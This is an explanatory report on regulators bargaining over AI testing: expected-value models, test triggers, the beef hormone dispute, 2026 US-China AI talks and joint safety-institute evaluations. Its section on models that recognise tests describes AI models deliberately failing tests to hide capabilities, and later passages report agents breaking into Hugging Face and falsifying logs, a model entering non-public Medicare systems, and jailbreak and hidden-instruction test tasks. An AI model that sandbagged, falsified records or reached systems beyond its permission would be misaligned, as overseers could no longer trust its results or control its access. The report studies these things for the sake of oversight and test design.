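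Suppose A and B can share 10 now or 8.5 in a year, when a laboratory trial with novices will report. Each is 80% sure that the trial will support its threat model, and both expect the side it supports to get 80% of the gain. Each therefore expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the 8.5, or about 5.8. Their expected shares add up to more than 10, so they wait. If the trial were so weak that the winner would get only 55%, each would expect 0.53 of the 8.5, or about 4.5, and they would settle now.

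Regulators who schedule an informative trial in the middle of their talks give both sides a reason to stall. To avoid this, they could finish the trial before they start bargaining, or sign now and let some terms depend on its result. Some litigants do something similar when they go to court but agree beforehand on a high payment if the defendant is found liable and a low one if not. Regulators could likewise set a minimum and a maximum for the extra testing that either of them might have to do as a result of the trial.

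### Experiments on self-serving beliefs

Yildiz's players can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Real negotiators may also come to believe what suits them. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments in which they and their colleagues randomly assigned people as plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit over a traffic accident. Both sides read the same case materials and privately guessed what a judge had awarded. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Legal costs rose as they talked, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

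The plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than the defendants' in a case where the plaintiff was asking for $100,000. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle. In one experiment, some participants learned their roles before reading the materials and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. This suggests knowing their roles affected how people read the evidence.

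The researchers then tried to reduce the bias. Telling people about it did little good, and neither did having them write an essay arguing the other side's case. Having them list the weaknesses in their own case helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 35% to 4%.

Other studies mostly support a link between bias and delay. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that the size of negotiators' biases strongly predicted how long their simulated strikes lasted. Babcock and Loewenstein also report a field study that found a similar bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. But a later experiment, *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, found that when the stakes were high, overconfident bargainers started far apart and still made concessions until they agreed.

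Bargaining over an accident for half an hour is very different from talks between governments, and Yildiz's theorem about quick agreement does not apply to it because a judge would set the award if the two sides failed to settle. The easiest remedy still seems worth trying. Before their first meeting, A could list the weak points in its belief that amateurs are dangerous, such as how often novices fail at laboratory work, and B could do the same for its belief about trained teams. A regulator that hosts a large developer has particular reason to do this, since it read the evidence knowing that a strict test would burden that developer.

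### Trades across threats

Regulators who fear different threats can trade testing commitments. Suppose A fears amateurs and B fears trained teams, and each is certain that only its own threat is real. A offers to raise its testing for trained teams by 2 if B raises its testing for amateurs by 2. Each counts the extra work as a loss of 2 and expects a spillover worth 4 from the other's tests, so each expects a net gain of 2 and they sign.

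| Which threat is real | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Amateurs only | 2 | −2 |
| Trained teams only | −2 | 2 |
| Neither | −2 | −2 |

A expects the second row and B the third. They can't both be right, and if neither is, both have paid for nothing.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that this kind of agreement is weak evidence that a deal is good. He imagines a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its rich neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the old way of life to end, and they expect the bridge to bring enough trade to end it. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but each group would oppose it if they shared the other group's expectations. Mongin calls agreement on a choice for conflicting reasons "spurious unanimity".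 He concludes that an outsider deciding whether to pay for the bridge can't rely on that agreement alone. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives a starker example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

Regulators could agree in this way on a rule to hold back an AI model if it fails a test and release it if it passes. Suppose regulator A wants the model off the market and is 80% sure it will fail, while regulator B wants it on the market and is 80% sure it will pass. Each sees an 80% chance of getting its way. The rule may still be good, but the case for it has to come from the quality of the test.

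Mongin also warns against relying on shared estimates when each person making them has private evidence. Suppose 5% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and someone asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. A person who drew white thinks the other probably drew black, so an even total seems unlikely. If both say an even total is unlikely, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is two, an even number. Two regulators could make a similar mistake if they share their conclusions but not their evidence.

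### The no-betting test

Rejecting every deal between people with different beliefs would rule out many useful ones. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test to separate the useful deals from wagers. Everyone affected must prefer the deal given their own beliefs, and there must also be at least one belief under which they would all prefer it, even if nobody holds that belief.

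In one of their examples, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. Each stakes a dollar on the outcome. Both expect to gain, but whatever one wins the other loses, so no shared belief could make the bet attractive to both. In another example, Agnes gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and Barry, an investor, gives it 30%. He puts up the $1 million it needs in return for half the profit. This deal passes because they would still want it if they both believed her estimate, since Agnes does not want to risk her own money and Barry does not mind the risk.

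The regulators' trade also passes. Let x be the chance that amateurs are a real threat and y the chance that trained teams are. A expects to gain 4x − 2 and B expects to gain 4y − 2, so both expect to gain under any shared belief that puts x and y above one half, such as the belief that both threats are real. A pure wager, in which the regulator whose threat turned out to be unreal paid 2 to the other, would fail because one would gain exactly what the other lost, so no shared belief could favour both.

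Once each regulator's consent shows that it prefers the deal, the test depends only on the payoffs. Unlike the earlier filter against bargains that one side expects to harm the other, it does not require the regulators to know each other's real beliefs. A and B could publish the shared belief that would justify their trade, and their legislatures could then ask whether both threats are plausibly more likely than not.

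The result depends on which scenarios the regulators consider. If they thought only one of the two threats could be real, x and y could not both be above one half, and the same trade would fail. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that adding a scenario everyone considers impossible can change the verdict. They accept this because, if the parties disagree, at least one is wrong, and all of them may be.

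Other economists limit which beliefs count. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong consider only beliefs that lie between those of the parties. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* that every party should have to gain according to every party's beliefs. The next table compares these requirements for two pairs of regulators. The regulators in the first pair are certain, as above. In the second pair, each regulator assigns a 90% probability to the threat it fears and 30% to the threat the other fears.

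| Who must expect everyone to gain | Certain regulators | Regulators at 90% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with any possible belief | Passes | Passes |
| Someone with a belief between the regulators' own | Fails | Passes |
| Both regulators | Fails | Fails |

For the second pair, averaging the two beliefs gives each threat a probability of 60%, so each regulator would gain 4 × 0.6 − 2 = 0.4. But A puts the probability for trained teams at 30%, so it expects B to lose 0.8.

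The no-betting test is the most lenient of the three, and a deal that passes can still harm everyone, as this trade does if neither threat is real. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may still be too strict for people without firm probabilities, which probably describes many regulators facing a new threat. For A and B, passing the no-betting test seems a reasonable minimum for signing, and passing the strictest test would be a reason to commit for longer.

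### The beef hormone dispute

One of the longest disputes between regulators over a common standard concerned growth hormones for cattle. Farmers in the United States and Canada used six such hormones, which their governments considered safe. The European Community banned them for its own farmers and in 1989 stopped importing beef from treated cattle. Many Europeans distrusted hormones after a scandal over Italian baby food made with veal from treated calves. Europe also had a large beef surplus at the time, so it had little use for drugs that would add to it.

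In July 1995, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards that treated the use of five of the hormones as safe. The new World Trade Organization (WTO) had begun to use Codex standards as a benchmark, so a country that wanted stricter rules now had to base them on a risk assessment. The vote gave the United States and Canada a legal argument, but it did not persuade the Europeans.

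The two countries complained to the WTO in 1996. Its Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that Europe could choose a higher level of protection than Codex, but had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. Europe kept the ban. In 1999, WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada against C$11.3 million. The United States put 100% duties on products including Roquefort.

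The EU commissioned new studies and in 2003 made its ban on one hormone, oestradiol, permanent, while calling the bans on the other five provisional. It claimed this met its obligations, and in 2008 the Appellate Body left the question unresolved. In 2009, the United States and the EU settled. The EU kept its ban but opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from untreated cattle, and the United States lifted its duties in stages. The quota began at 20,000 tonnes a year and later rose to 45,000. In 2019, the two sides agreed to reserve 35,000 tonnes of it for American farmers, phased in over seven years.

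Trade interests clearly played a part. The ban kept out competitors while Europe had too much beef, and giving those competitors a larger share of the market settled the dispute, although neither side had changed its mind about hormones. But protectionism doesn't explain everything. The ban applied to European farmers too, and Europe kept it through about a decade of retaliation. The Appellate Body overturned an earlier finding that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade, partly because it saw evidence of real public anxiety.

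Beliefs about the risk also differed. The international experts advising Codex considered residues from properly used hormones safe, while the EU's scientific advisers concluded in 1999 that oestradiol could cause cancer. Some Europeans may also have thought the risk was small but not worth taking for cheaper beef. Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed to the dispute, but beliefs and attitudes to risk seem to have kept the ban in place, while trade interests seem to have determined how hard both sides fought over it and what they would eventually accept.

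The settlement worked because farmers could raise untreated cattle for one market and treated cattle for another. AI regulators could sometimes reach a similar settlement, for example if a developer switches off a disputed feature in one country. They could not do so for an open-weight model, which people can download anywhere.

### Telling a dispute over beliefs from one over shares

A negotiator can learn why the other side objects from how it responds to different offers. If B is mainly worried about its share, it should become easier to satisfy when A offers compensation, such as staff, a larger role in writing the test, or the kind of market access that ended the beef dispute. A shorter agreement should also help, since B would be giving up less. If B really believes the test is useless, these offers will have less effect, and B is more likely to ask about the design of the next trial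 and to want to wait for its result.

A can also offer terms that depend on the evidence. Suppose B says there is only a 1% chance that an amateur could succeed with an AI model's help. A proposes that B pay 5 million for a full test only if an agreed trial shows that amateurs can succeed. By B's own estimate, the expected cost is about 50,000. If B refuses, it may be because it thinks the threat is more likely than it admits, or because it cares more about something else, such as protecting its developers. B may also have an innocent reason, such as a law that prevents it from promising money in advance, so A should ask before drawing a conclusion.

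Many disputes will involve both beliefs and shares. B may sign once the compensation is high enough, even if it still thinks the threat is not real. A should then check B's tests more closely, because B will be looking for a danger it does not expect to find.

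## Agreeing in advance what test results will trigger

Regulators who have agreed on a test and on who pays for it still have to decide what each will do with the result. If they wait until the result arrives, each can interpret it to suit the position it already held. They can avoid some of this by agreeing beforehand how each will respond. Regulators with rival beliefs can sometimes reach such an agreement, because each may expect the test to prove it right.

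### Why both sides may want the test

Suppose regulator A thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into a hospital's network, and regulator B thinks there is a 10% chance. They have a test that is positive for 80% of models with the capability and 20% of models without it. Each regulator will restrict the model if, in that regulator's estimate, the probability that it has the capability is above 30%.

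A positive result is four times as likely if the AI model has the capability as if it does not, so each regulator multiplies its odds by four. After a negative result, each divides its odds by four.

| | A's probability | B's probability | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.60 | 0.10 | A only |
| After a positive result | 0.86 | 0.31 | Both |
| After a negative result | 0.27 | 0.03 | Neither |

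The regulators disagree before the test but act the same way after it, whatever the result. A puts the chance of a positive at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, so it thinks B will probably impose restrictions too. B puts the chance at 26%, so it thinks A will probably lift its restrictions.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that, in general, each side expects new evidence to move the other's belief, on average, towards its own. Here, A expects B's probability to average 0.56 × 0.308 + 0.44 × 0.027 ≈ 0.18 after the test, up from 0.10. B expects A's to average 0.26 × 0.857 + 0.74 × 0.273 ≈ 0.42, down from 0.60.

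Neither regulator expects its own belief to change on average. If A expected to be more worried tomorrow, it should already be more worried today. But A thinks a positive result is more likely than B does, so A gives more weight to the result that would raise B's probability.

The more informative the test, the further each expects the other to move:

| Test | Average A expects for B | Average B expects for A |
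|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 80% detection, 20% false alarms | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| No errors | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Two regulators who each want to persuade the other therefore have a reason to pay for a better test. But as with the bargains Mongin warned about, their shared enthusiasm doesn't show that the test is any good, and it can also lead them to delay a settlement while they wait for the result.

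Kartik and his colleagues also show that both sides expect their disagreement to shrink on average, though a particular result can still widen it. Here a positive result increases the gap between the two probabilities from 0.50 to 0.55, even though it brings B over the threshold and both regulators now act. The regulators should therefore judge a joint test by whether it leads them to the same decision, even if their beliefs remain far apart.

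### When they disagree about the test itself

The theorem assumes that both regulators know how the test works. Suppose instead that B thinks the test detects the capability only 30% of the time, perhaps because the practice network looks nothing like a real hospital's, and still expects a 20% false alarm rate. To B, a positive result is now only 1.5 times as likely with the capability as without it, so a positive raises B's probability from 0.10 to just 0.14, and B does not act. A, which still trusts the test, raises its probability to 0.86 and acts alone, as it would have before the test. The gap between their probabilities has grown to 0.71.

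A smaller error would also make the arrangement fail. With a 20% false alarm rate, the test has to detect the capability at least 77% of the time for a positive result to raise B's estimate above 30%. By coincidence, the same minimum applies for a negative result to lower A's below 30%. If both regulators learned that the true detection rate was 70%, A would restrict the AI model and B would not, whatever the test result.

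### Why more results may not settle it

If both regulators know the test's error rates, they can reach agreement by testing more. Suppose they run the original test 100 times on separate tasks and get 60 positives and 40 negatives. The 20 extra positives multiply each regulator's odds that the AI model is dangerous by 4²⁰, or about a trillion, so both become practically certain that it is.

But 60 positives is a very odd result, because a dangerous AI model should have produced about 80, give or take eight, and a harmless one about 20. A sensible regulator would begin to doubt the error rates. Regulator A might conclude that the model is dangerous and sometimes hides it, while Regulator B might conclude that it is harmless and the grading counts too many results as positive.

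*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even a tiny amount of doubt about what the evidence means can leave two people in this position with very different beliefs after unlimited evidence. This can happen because further tests measure the rate of positives more exactly but don't reveal whether a dangerous or a harmless AI model would produce that rate.

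Whether the disagreement lasts depends on how each regulator treats surprising error rates. Suppose both think the chance that the true rate is far from the expected one falls with the square of the distance. They expected a rate of 80% from a dangerous AI model and 20% from a harmless one. A rate of 60% is 20 points from the first and 40 points from the second, so it is (40/20)² = 4 times as likely if the model is dangerous. A's probability that the model is dangerous ends at 0.86 and B's at 0.31, and a million more tests with the same rate would not change either. If B instead thinks generous grading makes 60% equally likely for dangerous and harmless models, B's probability stays at 0.10.

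If their doubts instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five points, a result of 60% is more than ten billion times as likely from the dangerous AI model, and both are convinced. Acemoglu and colleagues find the same division more generally. In their main example, lasting disagreement can arise when large surprises are rare but not extremely rare, and it disappears when the probability of a surprise falls with its size as fast as in a normal distribution. Regulators with little experience of a test have little reason to rule out large surprises.

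Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of inspectors looking for traces of a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would seem conclusive. But if the inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would suspect their instruments. Similarly, if a test flags every AI model, including old ones that everybody considers harmless, each new positive should worry regulators less.

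They also find that two people's beliefs can grow closer for a long time before diverging again. The first results give both people the same rough picture, and their different interpretations begin to matter only when they look for finer detail. Regulators may therefore be wiser to tie their response to a short, fixed series of tests than to promise action once the research is complete.

### Writing the trigger before the test

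A trigger that both regulators can apply consists of a test, its error rates, a threshold, a response and a deadline. An invented example about hacking shows how much the wording matters.

| Element | Wording that invites a dispute | Wording both can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A rigorous cyber evaluation | 300 attempts to break into a specified copy of a company network, on the release version, with safeguards off |
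| Error rates | A validated method | Flags 80% of reference AI models with the capability and 20% of those without it |
| Threshold | Significant capability | At least three successes |
| Response | Appropriate measures | No release for 30 days while the other regulator repeats the test |
| Deadline | Promptly | Report within five days, with the response starting the next day |

The error rates are the hardest part of the agreement to write. Evaluators need reference AI models already known to have or lack the capability. If a test flags 16 of 20 models that have it, the measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, and A and B need at least 77%. They would need hundreds of reference models to be confident the rate is high enough, and that many don't exist. A test with fewer false alarms would be more practical. If A and B cut the false-alarm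 rate from 20% to 10%, a positive result would raise B's probability that the model has the capability to 0.47 instead of 0.31, which leaves room for the true detection rate to be lower than B estimated.

The regulators should define the threshold as a test result. Both can see whether there were three successes, but A can't check whether B's private probability has passed 30%, and B would have a reason to understate it.

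The regulators gain most by signing before results exist. Afterwards, B could sincerely convince itself that the test detects only 30% of dangerous AI models, just as people in the bargaining experiments read the same case file to suit their roles. If B has already signed a document that puts the figure at 80%, it needs new evidence to change that figure. The agreement could allow for such evidence by letting either side suspend the response if a new run on the reference AI models shows a different error rate. B would still have to respond while it ran the check.

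The agreement must also cover refusal to take a test, since many tests are voluntary. Kartik and colleagues analyse a seller that knows roughly how good its product is and can pay for a public test. They find that the more informative the test is, the fewer sellers take it.

Suppose AI models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 (very unsafe) to 1 (very safe). Each developer knows its model's score, wants regulators to believe the score is high, and pays the equivalent of 0.2 for a test. If the test reveals scores exactly, developers with scores below 0.4 refuse it. A developer at 0.4 gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from testing and the same from refusing, because the average score of those who refuse is 0.2. If the test reveals nothing, all developers take it, provided that regulators would assume the worst of anyone who refused. A more informative voluntary test may therefore miss the developers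 that regulators most need to examine. To prevent this, A and B could treat a refusal as a positive result, if their laws allow it.

### Graded responses and fixed red lines

After one positive result, B still thinks there is a 69% chance the AI model is harmless. B would have good reason to reject a rule that banned the model at that point, but it might accept a month's delay. Regulators can get a firmer response by adding levels.

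| Results so far | A's probability | B's probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 0.86 | 0.31 | Hold release for 30 days and repeat the test |
| Two positives | 0.96 | 0.64 | Hold release until the developer has strengthened the safeguards |
| One positive, then one negative | 0.60 | 0.10 | Run a third test with a different team |

The last row needs an explicit rule because it returns both regulators to their original disagreement, with A in favour of holding the AI model back and B in favour of releasing it. A positive followed by a negative is also quite likely, with a 16% chance whether or not the AI model is dangerous. The figures assume that the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If the other regulator reran the same tasks with the same grading software, the second test might repeat the first one's mistakes, and B should not move all the way to 0.64.

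The alternative is a red line, a single threshold with one severe response. Outsiders can easily see whether an AI model has crossed it, and officials can't weaken the response by arguing that the result belongs one level lower. A red line also suits irreversible actions, such as publishing an open-weight model. But because the response is severe, a sceptical regulator has reason to demand a very high threshold or to dispute any result close to it.

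Graded levels seem the better choice when regulators disagree about threats, because a sceptic can agree to an inexpensive early response without accepting the more worried regulators' estimate of the risk. The draft Chinese framework uses green, yellow and red zones, and even the red zone allows for a decision based on the evidence.

### AI models that recognise a test

A negative result is weaker evidence if the AI model could tell it was being tested and hid what it can do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment raised this problem at a Brookings Institution event in October 2026. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he suggested that American and Chinese specialists exchange techniques for testing systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test.

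Suppose AI models with the capability recognise the test half the time and deliberately fail it when they do. The detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, while false alarms stay at 20%. A negative result now lowers A's probability that the model has the capability only to 0.53, so A keeps its restrictions. A positive result raises B's probability only to 0.18, so B still does nothing, and the test no longer affects either decision.

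Regulators can make positive results reliable enough to act on by checking them. If evaluators confirm each break-in by repeating the AI model's steps, they might cut the false alarm rate to 1%. A positive result then raises B's probability to 0.82, even though the AI model hides its ability half the time. A negative result still leaves A's probability at 0.48. So the regulators could agree that a confirmed positive triggers the response but that a negative is not enough to clear the AI model.

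That would be unfair to developers unless they had another way to get clearance. The regulators could require further checks, such as running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the scores, or training the AI model to do its best and then retesting it. The regulators should list these checks in the agreement, or A could keep inventing new ones.

Concealment also undermines the theorem about expected persuasion. With more than two levels of danger, the theorem by Kartik and colleagues requires that higher scores consistently indicate greater danger. Suppose harmless AI models score low, moderately dangerous ones score high, and the most dangerous hide their ability and score low. A worried regulator can then no longer count on the test to bring a sceptic closer to its view, even on average.

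The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026 give regulators some reason to take the possibility seriously. The US broadcaster VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. This is evidence that AI agents can corrupt the records evaluators rely on. It is weaker evidence that agents deliberately score badly on tests, because these agents displayed a dangerous ability and hid what they had done with it. Regulators should at least keep the logs where the model being tested can't change them.

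### The US-China dialogue, September to November 2026

The United States and China have started to discuss advance testing and alerts but have agreed on few of the details a trigger needs. The current series of talks began in the United States in September 2026. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the opening meeting. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

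The two governments describe the dialogue differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could complicate drafting if one side took "super intelligence" to mean only the most capable systems.

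Pre-release testing is mainly an American proposal so far. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced AI models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), reported that he also hoped to exchange norms for testing AI models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned AI's risks and benefits but not checks before release.

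The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He later told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). He still rejected global regulation.

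The most specific outcome of the talks, on weapons, was closer to a shared principle than to a trigger. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but gave no limits for military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Americans did not explain whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

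The table compares what officials had said publicly, up to the Shenzhen meeting, with the five elements of a trigger.

| Element | Pre-release testing | Incident alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Test or event | The United States wants to exchange testing norms | A "serious incident", undefined |
| Error rates | Not given | Not given |
| Threshold | Not given | Not given |
| Response | Not given | Notify the other government, with no next step |
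| Deadline | Not given | Swiftly |

The gaps in the alert system could be dangerous. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested to VOA that a likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

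An incident in June 2026 shows how far apart these thresholds are. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian statistics service for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required an alert, but Chan's probably would not have.

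The governments could use both, with a different response for each. Technical staff might report unauthorised access within three days, and senior officials might report harm to a hospital or power grid within an hour. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders themselves. She also separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks, but the first message should not depend on that distinction because the sender may not know which it is.

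Triolo argues that none of this can work until each government requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government can't alert others to an incident it doesn't know about.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI, citing the two countries' different perceptions of risk and a lack of data. The example of A and B suggests that the lack of data is the more serious obstacle to a joint test. Different perceptions can make both sides want a test, but they can't agree on its error rates without data. Bessent, for instance, blamed Chinese AI models for AI-based cyberattacks and called American developers the best defence. If Chinese officials are equally sure that American models are the danger, both governments might expect a joint hacking test to vindicate them, but neither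 would have much reason to trust a test that the other had designed alone.

Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss limited information about incidents, including what is already public. To begin drafting a threshold, each government could list the public incidents of 2026 that it thinks should have led to an alert, before seeing the other's list. The incidents on both lists would be the first agreed cases, and officials could then find out whether they disagreed on the others because of the facts or because of how much harm they think justifies a warning.

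The two sides scheduled their next dialogue for 27 November. Shortly before then, Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网), proposed that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That would be harder to agree on than incident alerts, because a government can send a warning by itself but needs power over developers to keep an AI model off the market. Until the American testing framework is no longer voluntary and China has a central body to run tests, the two governments could more credibly promise to notify each other of a positive result than to stop a release because of one.

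## Running joint tests and accepting results from abroad

A government that has promised to act on a test result needs to know that a team abroad would have got the same result. It can check by running the test jointly, which costs more than running it once, or it can accept the foreign result without repeating the work, which takes more trust. The Network has tried joint testing, and regulators of chemicals, security products and medicines have accepted each other's results for decades.

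### The Network's three exercises

The Network published joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later ones as of October 2026.

All three exercises tested whether institutes could get comparable results from a shared method, not whether they agreed about threats. No institute had to specify an attacker, set a threshold or act on a score. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to treat the February results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release.

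| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Unnamed; two agents in each half |
| Tests | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud and data leaks, hacking |
| Languages | English, with one test in 14 languages | Ten | Nine in the fraud and leaks half |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
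| Who ran the AI models | The three leaders | The three leaders and Australia | The two leaders, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office |

### One AI model, three scores

For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose public question sets that they knew were too easy to reveal anything new about Llama. They wanted to see whether three teams would get the same score. Their scores differed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, although all three had shown Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US scored it at 96.4%, the UK at 94.8% and Singapore at 89.9%.

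The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the gap came from limits on answer length and from how each team's software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The remaining 1.6-point difference between the UK and the US is about twice their combined margin of error, so it may not be due to chance alone. The UK had apparently used different worked examples.

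On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the US team got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. This time the gap came from the prompts, not the software. The US team had spent longer on its prompts, given detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the others gave basic instructions. If the test had measured a dangerous ability and the threshold had been 80, the US would have flagged an AI model that the UK cleared.

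Regulators need to treat these two gaps differently. The maths gap was mostly a mistake, and the teams were right to remove it. The reading gap reflects how hard each team tried. An amateur typing simple requests would get something like the British result, while a determined team would get something like the American one. Forcing the two scores to agree would throw away information that Regulators A and B both want.

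The Americans also ran a general knowledge test, MMMLU, in 14 languages. Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the team had given it worked reasoning examples only in English, which may have caused part of the difference.

### Translations and graders

In the multilingual half of the second exercise, Singapore ran over 6,000 newly translated prompts through two AI models and wrote the grading guide. Japan supplied translations, and the other members checked translations or graded answers in languages their staff knew. Australia and Japan repeated the runs in Mandarin and Japanese on slightly different computing set-ups. Every answer was graded first by a third AI model and then by people.

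In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that one of two AI models gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Most languages scored slightly below English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its rules. In Japan's own run, jailbreaking worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

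The automated grader's judgments differed from human judgments on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Most often, the grader had accepted an answer in which an AI model gave a warning and then the harmful content.

Overall disagreement rates can make an automated grader look better than it is. Japan's graders published full counts for 400 answers from each of two AI models. People judged 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the automated grader caught 41 of them. For the second model, it caught 11 of 30. Across both models, it missed 59 of 111 unacceptable answers, more than half, but disagreed with people on only 59 of all 800 answers, or 7%. A regulator relying on it would have estimated that about 10% of the first model's answers were unacceptable, when people put the figure at 20%.

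The same counts suggest how to save people's time. The automated grader never rejected an answer that people accepted, and everything it classed as a refusal was one. For the first AI model, people could have skipped those 108 answers and read only the other 292.

The human grading also had flaws, as did some of the prompts. Graders could see which AI model had written an answer and how the automated grader had scored it. French and English graders gave opposite verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection. Canadian graders pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a valid test under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there. The Malay translation changed a request to "forge" handwriting into a request to "copy" it, which sounds more innocent.

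In the hacking half, the UK gave Mistral Large the 40 tasks of Cybench, a public set, ten times each in English and Korean. It also gave the model 13,000 prompts from an internal French set, ten times each. The Network's summary gives these numbers but no success rates. It reports that reviewing went faster than in November because everyone had agreed on the prompts beforehand and used the same software, the UK's Inspect.

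### Testing AI agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The Network released the results on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine members took part, not including the United States.

Singapore led the half of the joint test that covered fraud and leaks, which had 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks directly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of the two AI models passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller model averaged 23%.

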